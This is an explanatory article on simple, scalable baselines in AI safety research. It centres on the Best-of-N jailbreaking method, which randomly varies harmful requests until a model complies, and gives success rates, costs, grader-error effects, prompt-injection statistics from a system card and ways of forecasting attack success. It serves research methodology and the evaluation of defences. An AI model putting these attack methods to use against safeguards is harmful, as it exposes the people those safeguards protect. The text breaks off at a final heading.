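# Simple scalable methods as baselines in AI safety research

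## What Best-of-N Jailbreaking showed, and the lesson drawn from it

In machine-learning research, a baseline is a simpler method that researchers run on the same task as a new one to measure how much the new one adds. AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, produces new methods quickly, and many of them have several parts, such as a search procedure or a second model that critiques the first. If a simple method does as well with the same resources (attempts, computing power, money or researchers' time), the extra parts added nothing. Researchers should therefore run a simple method first, preferably one whose results improve predictably as resources increase, and credit the more complex method only with its improvement over that baseline.

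The rule is associated with Ethan Perez, a research lead at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and with *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a paper Perez co-wrote. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give a harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse. The researchers showed that a very crude way of finding jailbreaks worked on every leading model they tried.

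### The method and the test

Best-of-N means making N attempts at something and keeping the best one, or stopping at the first success. In the jailbreaking version, a program randomly varies a harmful request, keeping it readable, and sends it to the model. It repeats this with new variations until the model gives a harmful answer or the program has made N attempts. Each attempt is independent of the others, and the program needs no access to the model's inner workings.

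Such a procedure can succeed often even when almost every attempt fails. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds on a particular request, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a thousand, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 succeeds almost always. Averages over single attempts don't show this. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a defence that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts on one small open-weight model, but an attacker with 100 tries per request still got a harmful answer on 12 of 100 requests.

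For this reason Hughes and colleagues reported the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful test requests on which at least one of N attempts gets a harmful answer. They took 159 direct requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing safeguards, and made up to 10,000 text attempts on each. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the initial grader, which judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and the researchers then read every answer it had flagged.

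At N = 10,000 the success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One unaltered request, sent once, got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.6% of cases, which is one request in 159. Much of the climb came early. A hundred attempts were enough for 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for about half the requests on GPT-4o, where a run of that size cost roughly $9 with the grader included. The cost analysis in the paper's appendix gives these figures for text requests:

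| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@500 | ASR@10,000 | Cost, N = 100 | Cost, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 81% | 95% | $3 | $321 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 66% | 89% | $9 | $866 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 80% | 92% | $13 | $1,311 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 57% | 78% | $14 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 35% | 64% | $22 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 23% | 50% | $34 | $3,428 |

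The rates rise regularly enough that Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to them, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) contradicts that fit. The method also worked on other kinds of input. With up to 7,200 attempts, it succeeded on 25% to 88% of requests given as images, depending on the model, and on 59% to 87% of spoken requests.

Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it gave the user relevant information, even if the information was incomplete, which raises these percentages. When Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter standard that required specifics of practical use, the number of requests on which one attack succeeded fell from 67 to 24 on one model and from 22 to 8 on another. Errors by the automated grader lowered Hughes and colleagues' percentages. When the grader wrongly marked an answer as a success, the run on that request ended, and if a human reader then overturned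 the grade, the request was recorded as a failure with most of its attempts unused. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of the Claude 3 Opus curve at large N to these errors, so the model's 92% is probably too low.

The researchers also tried the method on models with special defences. It had a 52% success rate against a model trained with circuit breaking, a technique that makes harmful output break down partway, compared with 94% against a comparable model without it. Against Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences, the success rate was 5% at first. It rose to 67% only after the researchers tuned the standing instructions that accompanied each request. Because that tuning relied on human ingenuity, the higher rate should not be credited to repetition alone.

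### Newer models and classifiers

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages describe the systems of 2024. The NeurIPS version of the paper (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) added o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, to the systems on which the method works. In the forum discussion under the announcement of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a team member reported a 69% success rate against the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with about 90% against GPT-4o mini. Reasoning seems to have helped without coming close to solving the problem. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) similarly found that o1-preview and o1-mini became much harder to attack when they spent more computation on each answer, even without training against those attacks.

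Zhang and colleagues reran the published method in 2026 with a hundred attempts per request. On three small open-weight models without extra defences, it succeeded on 89%, 92% and 62% of requests. They then added a defence that makes the model assess each request before answering, and the success rate fell to 3% on one model and zero on the other two. A more structured attack with the same number of attempts reached 67%, 22% and 15% against this defence, although the two attacks had been nearly equal on two of the three undefended models. Against a separate classifier that screened requests, random variation did better than the structured attack. The strength of this baseline therefore depends heavily on which defence is used.

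Companies now place classifiers around their models to screen inputs and outputs. In the forum discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the same member of the team expected such classifiers to change considerably how fast the success rate climbs with N. *LIAR* (2024) states that a filter for unnatural-looking text can easily catch randomly altered requests. The strongest evidence that simple repetition can fail comes from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). Its optimised search got past the classifiers guarding Anthropic's models and the input classifier of GPT-5, but a best-of-N version of the search made no lasting progress in the comparison experiment. That version sampled a different component from the one Hughes and colleagues varied, so the result does not show how often their method would succeed on GPT-5.

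### What random variation added

Plain resampling is even simpler than Best-of-N jailbreaking because it sends the same request many times and relies only on the model's own randomness. Hughes and colleagues compared the two methods with 500 attempts each. Best-of-N's random variations reached success rates of 66% on GPT-4o, 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 3.5 times the rate of plain resampling on two of the models and 22 times on the third. The preprint's text swaps the GPT-4o and Claude rates, as its cost table shows, so the 22-fold gain it lists for GPT-4o probably belongs to Claude. If so, plain resampling's success rate was under 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 19% on GPT-4o. The gap was larger with images, where 500 plain repetitions drew nothing harmful from Claude.

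Hughes and colleagues also tested how much of the method's success came from randomness in the model's answers and how much from variation in the requests. A model's answers vary between runs because software picks each word partly at random, and a user can reduce that randomness almost to zero. When the researchers did this, repeating the same text request did not raise the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. The success rate for randomly varied requests fell surprisingly little, from 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so most of the useful variety came from the requests.

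Repeated attempts are useful only if they can differ, which is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues found that in one arm of their first experiment, the request was fixed and the model's randomness was off, so all hundred attempts were identical, even though each stored answer looked genuine. They turned the randomness on and reran the whole set.

The successful prompts found by random search usually fail when sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent each one another hundred times. Text prompts produced another harmful answer only about 30% of the time on average, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. The text figure ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also looked for patterns linking the successful variations to the content of the requests and found no significant ones. A prompt's success depends largely on chance, as one would expect from a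 method that keeps sampling until an attempt succeeds.

### Against cleverer methods

Beating plain resampling is a modest achievement. The lesson people take from the paper is about elaborate methods, but its main experiments don't compare random variation with an optimised attack on an equal budget. The closest comparison is in the appendix on audio, where Hughes and colleagues describe several searches for a single alteration that would work on many spoken requests. A hand-guided search broke at best 5% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A greedy search, which kept whichever change helped most at each step, improved on the requests used in the search but failed on new ones, and an evolutionary algorithm showed no upward trend. Best-of-N reached 71% and 59% on the same two models, but it could find a different alteration for every request, while the searches had to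 find one for all of them. Hughes and colleagues also did not match the budgets.

Another experiment in that appendix supports the opposite conclusion. Each attempt used components drawn at random from a pool of 164 that an optimising algorithm had already produced. With text requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash, this took 63 attempts on average to reach a 50% success rate, whereas ordinary random variation had reached 42% after 1,000. With spoken requests it took three attempts, and the success rate peaked at 98%. These counts exclude the work of building the pool, which may have been considerable, so this experiment doesn't compare the methods at equal budgets either.

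Combining the two approaches gave the clearest gain. With an optimised component added, random variation needed 218 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 149 on GPT-4o to match the success rates it had reached alone after 6,000. The optimised component alone had a 6.3% success rate on Claude, so both parts were needed there. The large reduction in attempts suggests that clever design still adds something to a simple method.

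There is some evidence that elaborate attacks rely on repetition more than their descriptions suggest. In PAIR, a well-known attack, one model drafts requests and then refines them over several rounds. According to the analysis in *LIAR*, most of PAIR's success came from sampling many first drafts. *LIAR* also proposes its own best-of-N method, which gave its authors a reason to like that finding, but removing the refinement and measuring how well the attack still works is a sensible check.

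This supports trying the simple method first, because it needs few resources, is quick to build and sometimes clearly outperforms a more complicated one. One paper on jailbreaks cannot establish how often that happens in safety research.

### Where the lesson comes from

Hughes and colleagues came across best-of-N while testing audio models, after building the greedy search. If they had started with random repetition, they would have known early on what the searches had to beat. They call the method "simple, effective, and scalable" and recommend it for evaluating defences, but they do not draw this lesson or propose a general rule about baselines.

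The closest Perez's own writing comes to such a rule is *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024), a long page of advice for junior collaborators. It recommends an order in which to try methods, from quick prompting to slower training, and remarks that best-of-N "often gets comparable or better reward to RL" (reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs). Perez reasons that researchers who try the faster method first learn sooner whether an idea works, and can spot a faulty reward before spending days on training. This advice differs from a rule about credit, which concerns what a finished paper may claim for its method. The page mentions the jailbreaking paper to make a point about plotting data on logarithmic axes.

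Perez shows the same temperament in an interview published as *How I select alignment research projects*. He says he has no especially strong intuitions about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and that he simply goes ahead when progress looks possible. Perez is not known to have stated the general rule directly, and the paper written with Hughes and Mrinank Sharma, its other senior author, does not state it either. Attributing the rule to the group is a fair interpretation of the paper and Perez's advice read together.

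The idea is also older than any of them. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to computing power getting steadily cheaper. He argued that researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were constant, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem for a short-term gain, but far more computation becomes available over a slightly longer period than a typical project. Best-of-N jailbreaking fits this description well because it uses almost no knowledge of the model under attack and improves with more attempts. But Sutton's claim is about the long run, and a fair comparison with a baseline deliberately holds computation constant. Under that condition, he concedes, human knowledge would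 be one of the only ways to improve performance.

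## Choosing a simple baseline and comparing it fairly

A fair comparison requires choosing a specific simple method, and most tasks have several. Perez recommends an order for trying methods and advises skipping a step only for a very strong reason. Researchers can use this order to rank the candidates. It runs roughly from methods that need the fewest resources to those that need the most, so it also shows which less demanding methods a new one has to beat.

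### Perez's order of methods

| Method | What the researcher does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompting | Sends 10 to 100 messages to various models and rewrites the instructions after each kind of mistake | A little time, no code |
| A few examples | Adds 1 to 10 ideal answers to the prompt | Time to write good examples |
| Many examples | Puts as much labelled data into the prompt as will fit | A source of labelled data, and a longer prompt on every call |
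| Best-of-N | Draws N answers and keeps the one that a classifier or reward model scores highest | N times the cost of generation, plus scoring, but little tuning |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model on example answers | A training run, and tuning of settings such as the learning rate |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains the model by rewarding good outputs | Longer experiments, more computation and more complicated code |

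Best-of-N comes before any training in this order, and it uses the same reward that reinforcement learning would. Suppose a reward model is meant to score honesty but favours long answers. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will then tend to be long and no more honest than the rest, and anyone who reads a couple of dozen answers selected this way will notice. Reinforcement learning would also push the model towards long answers, but a researcher would see this only after a training run, and would then have to work out whether the reward or the training code was at fault. However, best-of-N selects among answers the model already gives, so it can miss faults in the reward that appear only once training has changed the model a good deal.

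For a finished paper, the natural baseline is the strongest cheaper method in the table that can do the task. A new reinforcement-learning method should be compared with best-of-N using the same reward, and a new fine-tuning dataset with prompting that uses examples from that dataset. Comparing costs is complicated because fine-tuning costs money once, while best-of-N adds to the cost of every answer. If a training run costs $1,000 and an answer costs one cent, best-of-16 adds 15 cents to each answer and becomes more expensive than fine-tuning after about 6,700 answers. Researchers who compare the two should state how many answers they assume.

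### Measuring how much the baseline recovers

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three comparisons that a new method needs. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the method and check whether the results get worse. In a simple baseline comparison, they test whether a simpler class of method does as well. In a state-of-the-art comparison, they test the method against existing ones of similar complexity.

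Papers often include ablations and state-of-the-art comparisons but omit a simple baseline, which neither can replace. An ablation can show that a part helps inside a large system even when a much smaller system would have done just as well. A state-of-the-art comparison can also miss a better simple method, because a field can improve on its own elaborate methods for years before anyone tries a simple one. Ellington and colleagues cite research on systems that recommend films or products, in which simpler methods could often outperform six of the seven neural methods that the researchers managed to reproduce.

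To put a number on the comparison, they define simple baseline strength:

simple baseline strength = (baseline − trivial predictor) / (new method − trivial predictor)

The trivial predictor gives a constant answer, such as the most common class, or follows a fixed rule that isn't fitted to the data. If it scores 50%, the baseline 86% and the new method 90%, the baseline's strength is 36/40, or 0.9, because it achieves 36 of the new method's 40 points of gain over the trivial predictor. A strength of 1 means the baseline matches the new method, and 0 means it is no better than the trivial predictor.

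The ratio depends heavily on the trivial predictor. If 80% of the test cases belong to one class, constant guessing scores 80%, and the same scores of 86% and 90% give a ratio of only 0.6. The ratio can also be high even when the improvement is useful. Going from 86% to 90% removes more than a quarter of the remaining errors. Researchers should therefore publish the three scores alongside the ratio.

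Ellington and colleagues applied the measure to 36 prediction tasks from studies that had proposed deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science* and the Nature and Cell families of journals. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task five times, each time writing and running one script within 30 minutes, without pretrained networks or graphics processors. The median strength across tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the median script matched or beat the published score.

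These tasks come from the physical and life sciences, not AI safety. Each has a fixed dataset with known answers, while a safety comparison often involves attacking or training a live model. The 95.5% therefore doesn't estimate how much of a safety method's gain a simple baseline would recover.

The result also has limits as a finding about science. The researchers excluded 23 of the 180 runs because they produced no usable predictions. Counting those runs as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the median. Some of the scripts were also not clearly simple, since the instructions required only a reasonable baseline and 47 of the 157 scored scripts used a neural-network library.

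For most tasks, the documentation the model read included the score it had to match, but this probably gave it little advantage. In a follow-up on nine tasks without that documentation, median strength was 0.88 when the model had the text of the original paper and 0.83 when it did not. The model's training data may still have included some of the papers or datasets.

The strength was below 0.5 on six tasks. All six supplied raw sequences, structure descriptions or atomic coordinates instead of tables of ready-made features, and all six had at least one failed run. But the baseline came close to the published method on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, so a researcher can't predict from the type of data where a simple baseline will fall short.

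The study's most useful finding for other fields may be how little time a decent baseline now takes. On the nine tasks, a single half-hour attempt had a mean strength of 0.88. Allowing five hours raised it to 0.96, but the difference was not statistically significant. For prediction tasks like these, the work involved is no longer a good excuse for lacking a proper baseline.

### Equal budgets and curves over N

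Ellington and colleagues took the deep-learning methods' scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods under the limits they had set for the scripts. Researchers who want credit for a new method should run it and the baseline on the same budget, which can be measured in attempts, money or computation. Attempts are easy to count, but an attempt that calls three models uses more computation than an attempt that calls one, so money or computation is usually a fairer measure. The total should include calls to the grader and any work done before the test, such as training an attack model.

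The budget for each method should also include tuning. If researchers try 50 settings of their own method but run the baseline once with its defaults, part of the gap they report comes from the tuning. They can avoid this by giving both methods the same number of trials, on tasks kept separate from the final test.

Even with matched budgets, comparing methods at a single value of N can be misleading. Suppose an elaborate method is deterministic, so it produces the same output every time, and solves 30% of tasks. A simple method has a 5% chance of solving each task on a single attempt. At N = 1, the simple method solves a sixth as many tasks as the elaborate one. It solves 26.5% at N = 6, 30.2% at N = 7, and more than 99% by N = 100. Which method is better depends on whether one run of the elaborate method uses more of the budget than seven simple attempts.

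The example assumes that every task is equally hard for the simple method. If that method instead always solved 5% of tasks and never solved the others, its average single-attempt success rate would be the same, but its curve would stay flat at 5%. The average cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers have to measure success at several values of N and plot the curve for both methods.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found such a reversal in real attacks. They compared the random variation used in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* with ADV-LLM, a model trained to produce jailbreaks, on the 159 HarmBench requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt. Random variation had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts its success rate was 92.6%,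 compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

In the same experiments, the simple attack did not always win, even with many attempts. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the trained attacker ADV-LLM reached 100% at N = 1,000, while random variation reached 97.6%. ADV-LLM may have had an advantage there because its developers trained it on a close relative of that model. A third attack, which also relies on a specially trained model, reached almost 100% on GPT-4.1-mini, beating random variation, which had outperformed ADV-LLM on that model. Feng and colleagues matched the number of attempts but did not count the cost of training the attackers, so a comparison by total cost could give a different result.

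AI developers face the same choice when they report how well their models resist attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, gives results for prompt injection by number of attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. On a benchmark of known attacks, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after 10 and 1.0% after 15. For the earlier Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

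A harder test used an automated attacker that its makers had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It made 200 attempts on each scenario. These are the results with the models reasoning before they act and without Anthropic's additional filters for injected instructions:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
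| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

Opus 5 is more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 when measured by single attempts, but the two are nearly level when measured by scenarios, where the difference of four could be chance. If every scenario had carried the same 2.68% risk, 200 independent attempts on each would have broken practically all 40. Thirteen were never broken in the Opus 5 tests, so the successful attempts must have been concentrated in the other 27. Readers can't work out either column from the other, which is a good reason to print both.

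Few developers report this much. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents of four companies in 2026, and only Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, which can hide a large difference between one attempt and many. An earlier VentureBeat article reported that in one test of computer use without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

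Finally, the number of tasks limits how small a difference researchers can detect. To save time, Perez suggests cutting a large test set to 1,000 examples or even 300. At a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 tasks, 6 with 300 and 8 with the 159 requests that Feng and colleagues used. Running both methods on the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually narrows the margin. Making more attempts on each task barely narrows it, because the sample of tasks stays the same.

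### Grader errors and repeated attempts

A larger N gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, independently each time, a method that never succeeds will appear to succeed on just under 10% of tasks at N = 10 and on 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% at N = 100. The inflation is smaller if the mistakes are concentrated in a few tasks. If only 2% of tasks ever produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts, false successes cannot exceed 2% of tasks, however many attempts the method makes.

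Grader errors also limit how often best-of-N can solve a problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) splits the success rate into the chance that the grader accepts some answer and the chance that an accepted answer is right. On any one task, more attempts raise only the first chance. For example, if 1% of answers are right and the grader accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. The success rate then cannot get much above 50% at any N.

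Small pilots tend to miss this problem. A bound in the same paper limits the drop in success rate from false acceptances to N times the average false-positive rate, where N is the number of attempts. With five attempts and a 1% false-positive rate, the drop is at most five percentage points, so a grader that looks adequate in a pilot can still greatly lower the success rate in a run of several hundred attempts.

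Successes that come late in a run are the most likely to be false. When the model almost never solves a problem, nearly every attempt is another chance for the grader to accept a wrong answer. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, human experts rechecked accepted answers and found that the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed. Language models that rechecked the answers underestimated this share, so a second automated grader is a poor substitute for a person here. The likely reason, given in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, is that a grader that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and other graders tend to accept it too.

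Researchers can test a grader's consistency by giving it the same material several times. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the grader judged each of 774 runs eight times and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them. Resampling the verdicts changed the main rates by less than one percentage point. This rules out random variation in the grader's verdicts as the explanation for a result, but not errors that the grader makes consistently.

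Feng and colleagues scored their attacks with two graders, and the success rates at N = 1,000 differed between graders by 0.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The choice of grader also changed the measured gap between methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, random variation trailed the third attack by about 1 point with one grader and by almost 5 with the other.

Researchers who know a grader's error rates can correct for them. If the grader accepts a share t of real successes and a share f of failures, the true success rate is (observed rate − f) / (t − f). With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, an observed rate of 10% becomes 5.6%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this kind of correction in a statistical test for certifying models as safe. The test kept the chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe model below 5% even with very unreliable graders, but it lost statistical power. Once f reached 0.5, it did no better than the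 simpler test used for comparison, and sometimes did worse.

That limit matters for best-of-N because f then has to describe a whole run of failed attempts. If a grader is wrong 1% of the time on single attempts and its errors are independent, f is 0.63 at N = 100, which is past the point where the correction stopped helping. It is better to have a person read the accepted answers, as Hughes and colleagues did, and to resume the run with its remaining attempts whenever the reader overturns a success.

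The attempts also need checking, because identical attempts on a deterministic system count as only one. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, N, which gave 0.97 to 1.00 in their main experiments. A low value is worth investigating, but it may have a harmless cause, such as a filter that returns the same refusal every time.

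### A checklist for reviewers

- Which cheaper method in Perez's order could do this task, and did the authors run it?
- Do they give the scores of the trivial predictor, the baseline and the new method, as well as any ratio?
- Did both methods get the same budget, counting training, tuning and calls to the grader?
- Do the authors plot success against N for both methods, and do the curves cross?
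- Is the gap between the methods larger than the margin of error for that number of tasks?
- How often does the grader accept at least one answer in a run of N failures?
- Did a person read the accepted answers, especially those that came late in a run?
- How many of the N responses to each task were distinct?

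## Forecasting what a simple method will do with more compute

A full curve of success against N is expensive to measure because most of the attempts go into measuring success at large N. If a simple method's results follow a known formula, researchers can measure success at small N and calculate the rest. They can then estimate how many attempts the simple method would need to match an elaborate one, and what those attempts would cost, before running them. The formulas below assume that attempts are independent and that each request has a fixed single-attempt success rate. They do not cover methods that learn from earlier attempts, which researchers have to measure directly.

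### The power-law fit

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rates of their random variations roughly follow this equation:

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

Here ASR is ASR@N written as a fraction, and the logarithm is natural. The constants a and b differ between models and kinds of input. Taking logarithms again gives log(−log(ASR)) = log a − b log N, a straight line with slope −b. Perez has written that the team saw the pattern only when they plotted −log(ASR) instead of the success rate, with both axes logarithmic. At high success rates, −log(ASR) is close to the failure rate. At a 90% success rate, it is 0.105.

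The fit takes four steps:

1. Run the method up to a modest N and estimate the success rate at smaller values of N by resampling the recorded attempts.
2. Pick values of N that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that the crowded points at large N don't dominate, and drop the first few.
3. Calculate log(−log(ASR)) for each value and fit a straight line against log N. The slope gives −b and the intercept gives log a.
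4. Put a larger N into ASR = exp(−a N^(−b)).

To test the forecasts, Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,000 attempts per request and predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech). The forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates and consistently too low for models with high ones. On some models, including GPT-4o, the measured line bent slightly downwards because failures declined faster than the formula predicts.

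The published ASR for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000. Between these points, −log(ASR) falls from 0.892 to 0.248, a factor of 3.59, while N grows by a factor of 100. That makes b = log 3.59 / log 100, or about 0.28, and a about 3.2. With these values, the formula gives illustrative estimates, not measurements, of 62% at N = 1,000 and 88% at N = 100,000. It also gives 57% at N = 500, which matches a published rate that the calculation did not use.

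Predicting beyond the data is harder than predicting between two measured points. Using only the published text rates at 100 and 500 attempts, the same calculation predicts the rate at 10,000 to within about 3 percentage points on all six models in the paper's cost analysis. The largest miss is on GPT-4o, where the predicted rate is 86% and the measured rate is 89%. However, this test is lenient because Hughes and colleagues estimated the early rates by resampling much longer runs, which makes them less noisy than rates from a real run of 500 attempts.

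Researchers can also solve the formula for N to find a break-even point. Suppose an elaborate attack succeeds on 70% of the same requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the worked example, random variation reaches 70% after about 2,700 attempts per request, which would cost about $370 at the published prices. If the elaborate attack costs more than that, random variation is cheaper. But the curve is so flat in this region that a small error in the forecast success rate causes a large error in the budget. If the forecast is off by 4.6 percentage points either way, the break-even point moves to about 1,400 or 5,500 attempts, or roughly $200 or $750. The forecast is therefore precise enough to compare methods whose costs differ tenfold, but not those whose costs differ by half.

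### Why the average follows a power law

A power law is surprising for independent attempts, because on one request with single-attempt success rate p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests in the jailbreaking data and for individual mathematics problems. The power law appears only in the average across requests or problems, because they differ enormously in difficulty.

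Three requests with success rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 show how this happens:

| N | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each request's success rate rises quickly once N is large enough, but the N needed differs between requests, so the average rises slowly. Beyond N = 1,000, only the hardest request still fails often, so the average failure rate also starts to fall exponentially. The slow rise can continue only if the test set contains even harder requests.

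Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The share of requests with a success rate below a small threshold is then proportional to the threshold raised to the power b. With b = 0.28, lowering the threshold tenfold roughly halves the share of requests below it. For example, if 20% of requests have a success rate below one in a thousand, about 10% have a success rate below one in ten thousand.

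This explains why Llama 3 8B did not fit the pattern. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts. Without a tail of nearly impossible requests to slow it down, the average success rate rose faster than any power law.

### Forecasting from the spread of difficulty

If the spread of single-attempt success rates determines the curve, researchers can estimate the spread and calculate the curve from it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a known exponent. The relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line, which is equivalent to reducing computation by at least 99%. On real data, with all the attempts included, the two methods gave similar exponents, so the advantage is in small runs.

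*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems with fitting a straight line. The points are not independent, because researchers calculate the success rates at N = 10 and N = 100 from the same attempts. The points also differ in reliability, which ordinary regression ignores. Some datasets may not follow a power law, and those that do may follow it only at values of N too large for a small run to reach.

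That last problem can ruin a forecast without warning. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2. The first term dominates at N = 1 but is negligible by N = 10,000. On log-log axes, a straight line through the failure rates at N = 1 and N = 10 predicts 0.05% at N = 10,000, but the true rate is 1.6%, almost 30 times higher.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates of the individual problems. They choose the curve that makes the recorded numbers of successes and attempts most likely. A request with no success in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that p is small, not that p is zero. They also make each new attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far, because easy problems contribute almost nothing to a forecast at large N. On earlier jailbreaking, mathematics and coding data, their forecasts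 for up to 1,000 attempts were the closest to the true rates.

Kazdan and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence against Hughes and colleagues' fit than it appears. The regression that Kazdan and colleagues write down takes the logarithm of the success rate once, and it sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Hughes and colleagues' formula takes the logarithm twice, so it cannot do that. Kazdan and colleagues also could not easily separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the beta fit on real data. In simulations, the rule helped most when there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones.

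Feng and colleagues use the same kind of beta fit in a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator:

forecast ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of attempts per request in the small run, N is the larger number of attempts being forecast, and α comes from the beta fit and has the same role as b. The formula divides the measured failure rate at n by 10^α for every tenfold increase in attempts. Suppose a run of 100 attempts succeeds on 75% of requests and α is 0.37, the fitted value for random variation against GPT-4.1-mini with one of the graders. The failure rate falls from 25% to about 11% at N = 1,000, so the forecast success rate is 89%. The measured success rate for that attack was 92.6%.

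Across 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, the mean error in predicting results at N = 1,000 from n = 100 was 1.66 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives this figure and the individual results average to it, but the introduction gives 1.25. The mean error was 12.04 points for a naive calculation that takes each request's observed success rate at face value, and so treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. The 86% reduction in error is therefore a gain over this weak baseline, not over the power-law fit of Hughes and colleagues. Feng and colleagues did compare their formula with the power-law fit in two settings, and theirs was more accurate in both.

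For random variation alone, the four errors average 2.8 points, and the largest is an underestimate of 6 points. Feng and colleagues also forecast the number of attempts needed to reach a 95% success rate. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted that three cases would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Researchers still have to fit the method separately to each experiment. Hughes and colleagues found similar values of b for many models, but Feng and colleagues' values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so researchers can't reuse an exponent from another attack or grader. The beta distribution passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations. When it failed, there tended to be too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

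### Whether the exponent stays constant

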